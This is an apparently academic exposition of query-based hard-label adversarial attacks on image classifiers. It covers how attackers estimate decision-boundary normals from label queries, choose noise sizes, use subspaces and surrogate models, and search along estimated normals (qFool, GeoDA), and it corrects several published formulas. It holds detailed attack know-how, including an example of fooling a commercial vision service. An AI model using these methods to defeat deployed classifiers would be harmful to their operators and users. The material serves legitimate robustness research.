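Very close to a boundary point, an image's label depends mainly on which way the boundary faces, so an attacker can estimate the normal vector by querying many images around the point and comparing their labels. HopSkipJump, GeoDA, QEBA and several later attacks do this with almost the same estimator.

### The estimator

Let $x_b$ be a boundary point and $w$ the true normal vector there. The version used by Rahmati and colleagues has three steps:

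1. Draw $N$ noise vectors $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_N$. Each has $d$ independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Query each noisy copy $x_b + \eta_i$. Set $y_i = 1$ if it is on the adversarial side and $y_i = -1$ if it is not.
3. Average the noise vectors with these signs, and scale the result to length 1:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\eta_i, \qquad \hat w = \frac{\bar\mu}{\|\bar\mu\|_2}.$$

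*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula. HopSkipJump instead draws random vectors of a fixed length $\delta$. This makes little difference for images, because in 150,528 dimensions a Gaussian vector's length is nearly always within 1% of $\sigma\sqrt d$. A probe of length $\delta$ therefore corresponds to $\sigma = \delta/\sqrt d$.

In the numerical example, the boundary point is $(0,0)$ and the normal is $(0,1)$. Suppose the attacker draws four noise vectors, measured in units of $\sigma$: $(1.0, 0.5)$, $(-0.4, -1.2)$, $(-0.9, 0.3)$ and $(0.6, -0.7)$. The first and third land above the boundary, on the adversarial side, so the attacker adds them and subtracts the other two. The sum is $(-0.1, 2.7)$, which points almost straight up. The vertical parts all add up because subtracting a downward vector adds an upward one. The horizontal parts have random signs and mostly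 cancel.

### Why the average points along the normal

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Split each noise vector into a part along the normal and a part along the boundary, $\eta = a\,w + b$, where $b$ is perpendicular to $w$. For Gaussian noise, $a$ and $b$ are independent. If the boundary is flat, the label depends only on the sign of $a$, so $y = \operatorname{sign}(a)$ and

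$$y\,\eta = |a|\,w + \operatorname{sign}(a)\,b.$$

The second term averages to zero, because $b$ has mean zero and is independent of $a$. The average of $|a|$ for a Gaussian number is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\eta] = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma\, w \approx 0.80\,\sigma\, w.$$

Rahmati and colleagues state this result as the mean of a Gaussian cut by a hyperplane. The noise vectors on the adversarial side make up one half of the Gaussian, and their mean lies along the normal. The other half mirrors the first, so negating its vectors gives more samples from the first half, and every query contributes to the estimate.

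### How accurate the estimate is

The average has the right direction only in expectation. With $N$ queries, $\bar\mu$ still contains a random sideways part. Changing the sign of a Gaussian vector that is independent of the sign leaves its distribution the same, so this part is just the average of $N$ random vectors in $d-1$ dimensions. Its squared length is about $\sigma^2 d/N$. The part along the normal has a squared length of about $0.64\,\sigma^2$, since $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is the length of the part along the normal divided by the total length:

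$$\cos(\hat w, w) \approx \frac{0.80}{\sqrt{0.64 + d/N}}.$$

A cosine of 1 means that the estimate is perfect, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to the normal. On a perfectly flat boundary, the noise size $\sigma$ cancels out and has no effect.

| Dimensions searched | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all pixel values) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 9,408 (a subspace) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
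| 2,352 (a smaller subspace) | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

The subspace rows compare the estimate only with the part of the normal that lies in the subspace, so they overstate its overall accuracy.

In the full space, 100 queries give an estimate about 89 degrees away from the true normal. When $N$ is much smaller than $d$, the cosine of this angle is about $0.80\sqrt{N/d}$, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. A single estimate with a cosine of 0.5 would take about 79,000 queries.

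*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the same expression for noise vectors that the attacker first makes perpendicular to one another. The expected cosine is $0.80\sqrt{N/d}$ for any $N$ up to $d$. At $N = d$ this is 0.80, compared with 0.62 for independent vectors, but at 100 queries the two values are practically equal.

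Rahmati and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any finite number of queries, not only in the limit. For $\sigma = 1$, with probability at least $1-\delta'$,

$$\|\bar\mu - \mu\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{d - 2/\pi}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta')}{N}},$$

where $\mu = 0.80\,w$ is the mean. (Their version multiplies the second numerator by $1 - 2/\pi$, which they take to be the largest variance of the cut Gaussian in any direction. It is actually 1, because the cut narrows the cloud only along the normal.) With 100 queries on an ImageNet image and $\delta' = 0.05$, the bound is about 39, while $\mu$ has length 0.80. It would take about 240,000 queries to bring the bound below the length of $\mu$. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about the direction at realistic budgets. It does show that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, a rate that Rahmati and colleagues use to divide a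 budget among iterations.

### What an inaccurate normal costs

Early in an attack, an estimate with a cosine of 0.02 can be enough to reduce the perturbation. Suppose the original image is 1 unit from a flat boundary, and the attack's first boundary point is 40 units from the original. HopSkipJump's first step also has length 40. With a cosine of 0.02, the step rises only 0.8 units above the boundary and otherwise moves sideways at random, which increases the distance from the original to about 57. The line back to the original falls 1.8 units in total, so it meets the boundary after 0.8 of them, 44% of the way back. This reduces the perturbation size to 31.4.

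Later in an attack, the estimate of the normal needs to be more accurate. In the numerical example, a step of length 1 along the exact normal reduces the perturbation size from 5 to 4.24. If the cosine between the estimated and exact normals is 0.2, the step reduces the size only to 4.89, and if the cosine is 0.02, the size rises to 5.08. This is a reason to use more queries per estimate as an attack goes on, as HopSkipJump and CGBA do by increasing $N$ with the square root of the iteration number.

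GeoDA searches from the original image straight along $\hat w$. If the boundary is flat, such a search meets it at $1/\cos(\hat w, w)$ times the shortest distance. In the example, the shortest distance is 3, so a cosine of 0.2 gives a distance of 15, three times the current perturbation size. Reza and colleagues identify this sensitivity to error in $\hat w$ as a weakness of searching along a single estimated line.

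### Errors from curvature

Real boundaries bend, so some probes get a different label than a flat boundary would give them. Chen and colleagues bounded the resulting error in the expected direction. Let $K$ be the largest rate at which the gradient of the score difference changes near the point, divided by the gradient's length there. No curvature at the point can exceed $K$. For probes of length $\delta$,

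$$\cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\bar\mu], w\big) \ge 1 - \tfrac{9}{8}\,(K\delta d)^2.$$

The proof divides the probes into three groups. Those that point far enough towards the adversarial side are adversarial however the boundary bends, and those that point far enough the other way are never adversarial. Only probes in a thin band between the two can get an unexpected label, and the bound uses the worst case for all of them. Since random directions in high dimensions are nearly parallel to the boundary, the band contains a large share of the probes unless $\delta$ is very small.

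HopSkipJump uses a probe length of $\delta = D_t/d$ at a distance $D_t$ from the original. The dimension $d$ then cancels, and the lower bound on the cosine becomes $1 - \tfrac98(KD_t)^2$. If the boundary's radius of curvature is at least ten times $D_t$, $KD_t$ can be taken as 0.1 and the cosine is at least 0.989. If $KD_t = 1$, the bound is negative and gives no useful guarantee.

Such short probes are probably more cautious than necessary. *QEBA* bounds the expected cosine of the estimate itself, where curvature has to compete with the much larger random error. In the worst case, curvature multiplies this cosine by

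$$2\left(1 - (K\delta/2)^2\right)^{(d-1)/2} - 1.$$

For an ImageNet image with $K = 1/D_t$, this factor stays above 0.9 up to $\delta \approx 0.0016\,D_t$, about 250 times the length that HopSkipJump uses.

Both results are worst cases, and symmetry can make the actual error smaller. A spherical or saddle-shaped boundary bends equally in opposite directions, so reversing the sideways part $b$ of a noise vector leaves the label unchanged. The sideways parts therefore still average to zero, and the mean still points along the normal. This curvature only makes one label more common than the other. The estimated direction is biased only if the boundary bends differently on opposite sides of the point, for example because of a fold on one side. In a ReLU network, whose boundary consists of flat pieces, probes that cross such a fold mix the normals of two pieces.

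### Errors from a point slightly off the boundary

Suppose the binary search stops a distance $h$ past the boundary. A probe then gets the original label only if its component along the normal $w$ is below $-h$, so the fraction of adversarial probes rises from one half to $\Phi(h/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The average's component along $w$ falls from $0.80\,\sigma$ to $0.80\,\sigma\,e^{-h^2/2\sigma^2}$, while its random sideways component stays the same size.

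HopSkipJump limits this error by tying the probe length to the precision of the binary search. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers that return random labels, writes the rule as $\delta = \theta\sqrt d$, where $\theta$ is the search's stopping distance. Since $\sigma = \delta/\sqrt d$, this sets $\sigma = \theta$. Because $h$ is at most $\theta$, $h/\sigma$ is at most 1, so at worst about 84% of the probes are adversarial.

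Chen and colleagues also correct for uneven labels. They subtract the average label $\bar y$ from each label before averaging:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \bar y)\,\eta_i.$$

If 84 of 100 probes are adversarial, then $\bar y = 0.68$. Each adversarial probe has a weight of 0.32, and each of the other 16 has a weight of −1.68, so the total weights of the two groups are equal in magnitude. The corrected estimate therefore points from the average of the noise vectors that kept the original label to the average of those that produced an adversarial label.

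The correction leaves the expected direction unchanged but reduces the random error. Chen and colleagues proved that it lowers the variance once the average label is large enough compared with $1/\sqrt N$, which for 100 probes means labels split more unevenly than about 55 to 45. When the boundary is flat and there are far fewer queries than dimensions, the cosine changes as follows relative to its value for a point exactly on the boundary.

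| $h/\sigma$ | Adversarial probes | Cosine without the correction | Cosine with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 1 | 84% | 61% | 83% |
| 2 | 98% | 14% | 45% |

If every probe returns the same label, the corrected estimate is zero, while the uncorrected one is a random direction that contains no information about the boundary.

### Choosing the noise size

The attacker needs noise large enough to reach the other side of the boundary but small enough that the boundary is nearly flat within its range. Rahmati and colleagues showed both limits by querying 1,000 noisy copies of one boundary point at different values of $\sigma$. When the noise was too small, every copy was adversarial because the point itself was slightly past the boundary. When it was too large, every copy was again adversarial because heavily noised images lose their original label. Rahmati and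 colleagues therefore choose $\sigma$ so that the two labels come up about equally often. In a targeted attack, very large noise should instead make almost every copy non-adversarial, since a heavily noised image rarely has the target label.

A short calculation shows where the best size lies. The offset $h$ shifts the balance between the labels by $h/\sigma$, measured in standard deviations of the normal part of the noise. A mean curvature $\bar\kappa$ shifts it by $\tfrac12\bar\kappa d\,\sigma$, because the boundary moves by about $\tfrac12\bar\kappa$ times the squared length of the noise. If the boundary wraps around the original image, the shifts add up, and their sum is smallest at

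$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{|\bar\kappa|\,d}}.$$

If the boundary bulges toward the image, the shifts have opposite signs and cancel at the same value of $\sigma$. The attacker doesn't know $h$ or $\bar\kappa$ but can count labels, so an even split between the labels is a practical guide for choosing $\sigma$.

Chen and colleagues tested how probe length affects the estimate on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the estimate with the true gradient at iterations 10 to 60, using probes from a hundredth to a hundred times their proposed length. The proposed length gave the highest average cosine similarity, and the correction for uneven labels helped most at the other lengths. But the proposed length in this test was $10\,\theta\sqrt d$ times the current distance, while the algorithm's formula has no factor of 10. The experiment therefore supports somewhat longer probes than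 the formula gives.

Number formats also limit how small the noise can be. On a scale from 0 to 1, HopSkipJump's probes change each pixel value by about $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ at a distance of 10 from an ImageNet original, and by about $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$ at a distance of 1. 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so many of these changes would disappear in rounding.

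Online services usually accept 8-bit images, whose pixel values are 0.004 apart. For these, QEBA rounds each noisy image before submitting it and averages the rounded perturbations instead of the intended ones, so that the average matches what the classifier received. This does not help when the noise is so small that every copy rounds to the same image. Noise of one brightness level per pixel value has a length of about 1.5 on an ImageNet image, which sets a rough minimum scale for attacks on such a service.

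### Estimating the normal in a subspace

Since the accuracy depends on $d/N$, an attacker can improve it by reducing $d$ instead of raising $N$. QEBA keeps HopSkipJump's loop but draws the noise from a subspace of $n$ dimensions. It offers three ways to build one:

- The spatial version draws noise on a small grid and enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly.
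- The frequency version draws random low-frequency DCT coefficients.
- The intrinsic version uses other networks whose gradients the attacker can compute. It averages the gradients of five such networks on each of 280,000 images and keeps the directions in which these averages vary most.

All three versions use 9,408 dimensions on ImageNet. The first two rely on gradients tending to be similar at neighbouring pixels. The intrinsic version learns the subspace from data, but it did no better than the others in QEBA's tests, possibly because 280,000 images are few for a space of 150,528 dimensions.

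Noise from a subspace contains no information about the part of the normal outside it. Let $\rho$ be the length of the normal's projection onto the subspace, where 1 means that the subspace contains the whole normal. The estimate's cosine with the full normal is then

$$\cos(\hat w, w) \approx \rho\,\frac{0.80}{\sqrt{0.64 + n/N}}.$$

The cosine cannot exceed $\rho$, however many queries the attacker uses. When queries are few, the subspace still helps if $\rho$ is greater than $\sqrt{n/d}$, which is 0.25 for a subspace of 9,408 dimensions. A random subspace has almost exactly this value of $\rho$, so it doesn't help.

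QEBA reports $\rho = 0.5$ for a subspace of this size. With 100 queries, the cosine is 0.04 in the subspace, compared with 0.02 in the full space. (The paper gives about 0.06, but its formula yields 0.04, or at most 0.05 with the largest constant its theorem allows.) At this value of $\rho$, the full space is better only above about 59,000 queries per estimate. Few attacks use that many, which is consistent with the smaller perturbations that QEBA found with all three subspaces.

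Restricting probes to a subspace also makes the labels more balanced. A probe of a given length moves $\rho\sqrt{d/n}$ times as far perpendicular to the boundary as it would in the full space (here, twice as far), so the same offset $h$ has less effect on the balance.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) replaces the flat subspace with a generator, a network $G$ that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. The attack adds noise $u$ to the latent code, queries the resulting image, and averages the vectors $u$, each signed according to the returned label. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $G$, a small change $u$ in the code changes the image by about $Ju$. The label depends on the sign of $w \cdot Ju = (J^{\top}w)\cdot u$, so the average estimates the direction of $J^{\top}w$, the normal in latent coordinates. This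 attack also cannot detect any part of the normal that the generator cannot produce.

### Using another model's gradient

An attacker with full access to a different model, called a surrogate, can compute that model's normal vector $g$ near the same image. Different networks often share adversarial directions, so $g$ may be a useful first guess. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between $g$ and the true normal. By the accuracy formula, a guess with $\alpha = 0.1$ is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,400 queries in the full space.

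GeoDA uses the guess by drawing more of its noise along $g$. The noise has the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \beta I + (1-\beta)\,g g^{\top},$$

where $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the noise is ordinary. For any covariance, the average $\mathbb{E}[y\eta]$ points along $\Sigma w$, so here it points along

$$\beta\,w + (1-\beta)\,(g\cdot w)\,g.$$

The second term pulls the estimate towards $g$, in proportion to how well $g$ matches the normal. The choice of $\beta$ matters a great deal in high dimensions. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 queries, $\beta = 0.5$ improves the cosine by only about half a percent, and $\beta$ has to fall to about 0.003 to nearly double the cosine. Rahmati and colleagues found that a ResNet-34 surrogate improved their attack on a ResNet-50, although two networks of the same family are a favourable case.

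Ma and colleagues instead measure how much weight to give each surrogate. Their attacks build on Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction $v$ from the original image in which the boundary is nearest. They estimate the gradient, with respect to $v$, of the distance to the boundary along $v$. When the boundary is flat, this gradient points opposite to the part of the normal perpendicular to $v$, so almost the same analysis applies.

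The simpler method, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the surrogate's gradient as one more noise vector. It uses one query to decide whether to add or subtract the gradient, and gives it the same weight as each random vector. An accurate surrogate can therefore make the estimate worse. With 200 vectors on a CIFAR-10 image, the expected cosine is about 0.20 without a surrogate but only 0.07 with a perfect one, because the 199 random vectors outweigh its gradient. The surrogate helps only if $\alpha$ is between about 0.014 and 0.61.

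Prior-OPT, the better method in theory, first combines the random vectors into a single direction. It then uses binary search to measure how fast the distance changes along that direction and along each surrogate gradient, and weights them accordingly. With one surrogate and $q$ vectors in total, the squared cosines nearly add up:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] \approx \alpha^2 + 0.64\,\frac{q}{d}\,(1-\alpha^2).$$

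For an ImageNet image and 100 vectors, a surrogate with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a cosine of about 0.10, nearly all of it from the surrogate. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the cosine is 0.023, barely above the 0.021 without a surrogate. A poor surrogate therefore does not lower the cosine in this formula, but the formula leaves out the extra queries for the binary searches.

The experiments show that this cost matters. In untargeted attacks on ViT, a transformer network, Ma and colleagues measured the following mean perturbation sizes.

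| Method and surrogates | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, no surrogate | 25.3 | 4.6 |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 11.3 | 3.6 |

Using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the only surrogate helped slightly at first but made the final result worse. Adding ConViT, which is closer in design to the victim, more than halved the perturbation at 2,000 queries. In targeted attacks on the same victim, even using both surrogates gave a worse result after 20,000 queries than using none, with a mean perturbation of 12.7 against 8.3. One likely reason is that the direction towards the target class in one model may lead to a different class in another, so Prior-OPT has to choose a substitute target for each surrogate.

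*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* also warns that surrogates lose much of their value when their architecture differs from the target's, and suggests training an ensemble to reduce this. How the models were trained also matters. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared loss gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the gradients of robust models align better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures and sizes. It took these gradients at the images rather than at boundary points, so they are only indirect evidence about normal vectors.

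An attacker without a surrogate can use earlier estimates from the same attack as a guess at the current normal. Rahmati and colleagues suggest either drawing more noise along the previous normal or averaging the new estimate with older ones, with more weight on recent iterations. This requires no extra queries, but it works only if the normal changes little from one boundary point to the next.

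## The hyperplane assumption and the step along the normal

In the numerical example, the boundary was flat, and HopSkipJump's step worked better the longer it was. As the step along the estimated normal gets longer, the line from the original image to the end of the step gets closer to parallel with the normal. In the limit, the two are parallel, so the attacks qFool and GeoDA skip the step and search from the original image straight along the estimated normal until the label changes.

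The hyperplane assumption is that the decision boundary near the original image is flat. Under this assumption, a step along the boundary's normal is the best possible move. How well the step works on a real network depends on how flat the boundary actually is and how accurately the attacker knows the normal.

### The shortest way to a flat boundary

Let $x$ be the original image, $x_b$ a boundary point and $w$ the normal vector there. The hyperplane assumption replaces the boundary with the plane

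$$\{z : w \cdot (z - x_b) = 0\}.$$

The distance from $x$ to this plane is $r = w \cdot (x_b - x)$, and a perturbation $v$ reaches the plane if $w \cdot v = r$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w \cdot v \le \|w\|_2\|v\|_2 = \|v\|_2$, so no perturbation smaller than $r$ can reach it. The only perturbation of size $r$ that reaches it is $v = r\,w$.

In the example, $x = (4,-3)$, $x_b = (0,0)$ and $w = (0,1)$, which gives $r = 3$ and $v = (0,3)$. A search straight up from the original image reaches the optimum $(4,0)$ in one round, while HopSkipJump's first step only reduces the distance from 5 to 4.24.

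*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already used this projection in an attack with full access to the network. It computes the direction and length of the step from the scores and their gradients at the current image, then repeats from the new image. An attacker who sees only labels has to estimate the direction, and finds the length by binary search.

DeepFool can also compare the distances to all the neighbouring classes and step towards the nearest. A hard-label attacker knows only the normal of the surface that contains $x_b$, and that surface may belong to a more distant class. Further rounds can partly correct this. If all the surfaces are flat, the region of the original label is a polyhedron, and the ray along one face's normal leaves it either through that face or, sooner, through another one. In the second case the new face's plane is closer, and the next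 round uses its normal. With exact normals the distance therefore never increases, but the search can still end at a face that is not the nearest.

### Other norms

The same argument works for other measures of size. Hölder's inequality generalises Cauchy–Schwarz: if $1/p + 1/q = 1$, then $w \cdot v \le \|w\|_q\|v\|_p$. A perturbation that reaches the plane therefore has an $\ell_p$ size of at least $r/\|w\|_q$. It attains this minimum when each $v_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ and a magnitude proportional to $|w_i|^{q-1}$. The condition $w \cdot v = r$ then fixes the scale:

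$$v_i = r\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\,|w_i|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^q}.$$

For $p = 2$, $q$ is also 2 and the formula again gives $r\,w$. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, $q = 1$ and every number changes by the same amount, $r/\|w\|_1$. For the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes, the best perturbation changes only the number with the largest $|w_i|$.

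In the shared example the normal lies along an axis, so all three perturbations are the same. They differ if the normal is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the plane is still 3 units away:

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | $\ell_2$ size | $\ell_\infty$ size | $\ell_1$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | (1.80, 2.40) | 3.00 | 2.40 | 4.20 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | (2.14, 2.14) | 3.03 | 2.14 | 4.29 |
| $\ell_1$ | (0, 3.75) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

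Rahmati and colleagues' general formula for GeoDA lacks the factor $|w_i|^{q-1}$. It gives a vector of equal-sized changes for every $p$, so it does not reduce to the normal at $p = 2$. This looks like a mistake in the text, since DeepFool's version has the factor and GeoDA's $\ell_2$ update uses the normal. The $\ell_\infty$ formula is correct.

Sparse attacks change as few pixel values as possible. The $\ell_1$ solution changes only one, but moving it far enough to cross the estimated plane would usually take it outside the range from 0 to 1. GeoDA therefore selects the $k$ largest entries of the estimated normal and sets the corresponding pixel values to 0 or 1, depending on each entry's sign. A binary search finds the smallest $k$ that takes the image past the plane. This search makes no queries to the model, so its result depends on how well the plane approximates the boundary.

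With 10,000 queries, the sparse attack changed a median of 2.36% of the numbers in an image, and the classifier mislabelled 91% of the altered images. With 500 queries, the figures were 4.29% and 88%. SparseFool, an attack with full access to the network, changed 0.23% and succeeded on every image.

These success rates are weak evidence for flatness. In an ImageNet image, 2.36% is about 3,550 color values, and changing each by half the brightness range gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 30. A change this large may alter the classifier's label for many images, wherever the plane is. Rahmati and colleagues also moved the plane further from the original image, which raised the success rate but required changing more pixels.

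### qFool

Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, introduced the search along an estimated normal for attackers who see only labels. They based it on the finding of Fawzi and colleagues that the boundary has little curvature near adversarial examples. If so, the normal at any nearby boundary point is almost the same as the normal at the nearest one. Their attack, qFool, has three steps:

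1. Add Gaussian noise to the original image until the label changes, then use binary search to find a boundary point.
2. Estimate the normal there from the labels of random probes.
3. Search from the original image along the estimated normal until the label changes.

The image from step 3 becomes the starting point for another round. In each round, qFool queries probes in small batches, updating its estimate and repeating the search after each batch. It moves to the next round when another batch no longer reduces the perturbation enough to justify the extra queries. With 10,000 queries, no image needed more than four rounds, and the last round typically used most of the queries. A rough estimate is enough for an early round, which only has to bring the starting point closer.

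Having few rounds also saves time, because the probes in a batch don't depend on one another and the attacker can submit them together. Boundary Attack took about 500 successive iterations to use the same 10,000 queries.

On ResNet-50, qFool's mean squared perturbation after about 10,000 queries was $1.03 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $1.15 \times 10^{-3}$ for Boundary Attack. These correspond to $\ell_2$ norms of about 3.9 and 13.2. Liu and colleagues also attacked Google's vision service using only its top label. In the two successes they show, the service labelled a dog "hair" after 1,500 queries and a flag "sky" after 500.

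The targeted version of qFool drops the search along the normal. A targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class, which is far from the original image, and the boundary between the two was judged too curved to treat as flat. Targeted qFool instead takes a small step along the normal from the boundary point, then searches the line from the original image through the end of that step, much as HopSkipJump does. It progressed faster than Boundary Attack at first, but the two were level at about 100,000 queries.

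### GeoDA and its convergence theorem

GeoDA, which shares two authors with qFool, turns the same idea into a general method for untargeted attacks. After finding a first boundary point $x_0$, it divides the remaining queries among $T$ rounds. Round $t$ has three steps:

1. Estimate the normal $\hat w$ at $x_{t-1}$ with $N_t$ probes.
2. Turn it into a search direction $v_t$ for the chosen norm, which is $\hat w$ itself for $\ell_2$.
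3. Find the point where the ray from $x$ along $v_t$ meets the boundary, and call it $x_t$.

Each new ray starts from the original image, so a round reuses only the previous round's boundary point, where it estimates the normal. If the boundary were flat and the normals exact, the first round would find the closest boundary point. Later rounds correct for curvature, because the normal at a closer boundary point usually gives a better estimate of the shortest direction to the boundary.

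Rahmati and colleagues proved that this correction converges if the normals are exact and the curvature is limited. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest boundary point, $r_t$ the distance after round $t$, and $\kappa = 1/R$ the bound on curvature. If $\kappa r < 1$, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{r_{t+1} - r}{r_t - r} = \lambda < 1.$$

Each round eventually removes a fixed share of the remaining excess distance.

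### The search on a circle

A circular boundary shows where this condition comes from. Let the circle have radius $R$, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle, seen from the original image, between the current boundary point and the nearest one. The normal at the current point lies along the radius, and the next ray is parallel to it, so the normal's angle is $\theta_{t+1}$. The current point's sideways distance from the line through the original image and the centre is $r_t \sin\theta_t$ when worked out from the image and $R\sin\theta_{t+1}$ when worked out from the centre. Therefore

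$$\sin\theta_{t+1} = \frac{r_t}{R}\,\sin\theta_t.$$

Once $r_t$ is close to $r$, each round multiplies the angular error by about $r/R$. For small angles, the excess distance is proportional to the square of the angle, so each round multiplies that distance by about $(r/R)^2$.

The published proof contains the same relation between the sines but gives a different rate, $\lambda = r^2(R-r)/(R^2(R+r))$. The proof combines a distance formula for a boundary that wraps around the input with one for a boundary that bulges toward it. With $r = 3$ and $R = 10$, the published rate is 0.048 and the correct one is 0.09. The search still converges, but more slowly than the theorem's formula implies.

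In the numerical example, suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 10 whose nearest point is still $(4,0)$, at distance 3. The attack starts from a boundary point 4 units to the left of $(4,0)$ and knows each normal exactly. The distances are then:

| Boundary | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wraps around the input | 4.55 | 3.18 | 3.017 | 3.002 |
| Bulges toward the input | 5.54 | 3.37 | 3.036 | 3.003 |

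On the wrapping boundary, the normal leans to the same side as the current point, but less, so the rays turn steadily towards the shortest direction. On the bulging boundary, the normal at a point on the left leans to the right, towards the centre of the circle. The next ray therefore lands on the right and the one after that on the left, so the angular error changes sign in every round as the search approaches the optimum.

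A circular boundary that wraps around the original image cannot make the search diverge. The angle at the centre is always smaller than the angle at the original image, unless the attack starts exactly opposite the nearest point. The condition $\kappa r < 1$ also holds unless the image is at the centre, because any other point inside the circle is less than one radius from it. The condition therefore matters only for bulging boundaries. Rahmati and colleagues say that a similar proof covers these, but in their sketch the distance falls as the angle grows, when it actually rises.

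If a boundary bulges with a radius smaller than $r$, each round makes the angular error larger. With $r = 3$ and $R = 2$, an attack that starts only 0.2 units to the side of the nearest point goes through distances of 3.02, 3.04, 3.09, 3.24 and 4.01. The next ray misses the circle. This happens as soon as

$$\sin\theta > \frac{R}{R+r},$$

because the centre is $R + r$ away and the ray passes it at a distance of $(R+r)\sin\theta$. In this example, the limit is 0.4, or about 24 degrees.

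A diverging search wastes queries, but the attacker can still keep the best image found so far. Averaging can reduce the swings. If the attacker searched along the average of the new normal and the previous search direction, each round would multiply a small error by $(1 - r/R)/2$. In the diverging example this is −0.25, compared with −1.5 without averaging. GeoDA's option of averaging new normals with older ones could therefore help on bulging boundaries, in addition to reducing random error.

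For an image, the boundary can curve differently along many more directions than it can for a circle. Close to the nearest point, the errors along the principal directions evolve separately. Each round multiplies the error along direction $i$ by $\kappa_i r$, where the curvature $\kappa_i$ is negative for a bulge. One sharply bulging direction is enough to make the search diverge, even if the mean curvature is close to zero. Paiton and colleagues found principal curvatures of both signs at every boundary point they measured, so GeoDA's premise of low mean curvature does not by itself guarantee convergence.

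Curvature estimates made during attacks support dropping the search along the normal in targeted attacks. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, fitted circles to the boundary using only labels and expressed curvature relative to the current distance from the original image. For targeted attacks on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, at distances between 30 and 80, the average values correspond to a radius of about 1/31 to 1/26 of the distance. If the target region were a ball of that radius, a ray would have to point within about 2 degrees of its centre to hit it.

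These values probably exaggerate the curvature, because Sun measured it in a plane built from an estimated normal. That plane may contain little of the true normal, in which case the boundary looks more sharply bent within it. Three robust ResNet-50 networks had much lower values, about 1 to 11, but most of these still exceed 1, the value at which a circle's radius equals the current distance.

The choice of search path can also keep an attack from missing the boundary. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* contrasts qFool and GeoDA, which approximate the boundary as flat, with CGBA, which searches along a semicircle that is guaranteed to cross the boundary whatever its curvature.

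### When the normal is only an estimate

So far the normals have been exact. If the boundary is flat but the estimate $\hat w$ has a cosine of $c$ with the true normal, the ray along $\hat w$ reaches the boundary at distance $r/c$, because each unit of distance along the ray moves a point only $c$ closer to the plane.

In the shared example, GeoDA reaches the optimum of 3 only with the exact normal. The estimate from four probes in the previous section had a cosine of 0.9993 with it and would give 3.002, but so few probes can be this accurate only in two dimensions. A cosine of 0.8 gives 3.75, and a cosine of 0.6 gives 5, which is no better than the starting point.

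In general, a round reduces the distance only if $c > r/r_t$. When the boundary is flat, $r/r_t$ is the cosine between the current direction and the true normal, so the new estimate must be closer to the normal than the current direction is. This is easy early on, when the current point may be 100 times as far away as the nearest boundary point and any $c$ above 0.01 reduces the distance.

More rounds do not reduce this error. On a flat boundary, every round ends at $r/c$, where $c$ depends only on that round's probes. If the boundary were flat, the attacker should therefore use the whole budget for one estimate.

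Even then, the result would be far from optimal. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the accuracy of such estimates. With 1,000 mutually perpendicular probes on an ImageNet image, the formula gives a typical cosine of 0.065, so the ray reaches the boundary at about 15 times the shortest distance.

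### Dividing the queries among rounds

GeoDA has to balance curvature, which calls for more rounds, against random error, which calls for more probes in each. Rahmati and colleagues bound the total error from having finitely many probes by a multiple of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\lambda^{T-i}\, r_i}{\sqrt{N_i}}.$$

Each term is the error from one round. The factor $1/\sqrt{N_i}$ is the usual rate at which averaging reduces error, and $\lambda^{T-i}$ is how much the later rounds shrink an earlier error, so errors in the last rounds count the most.

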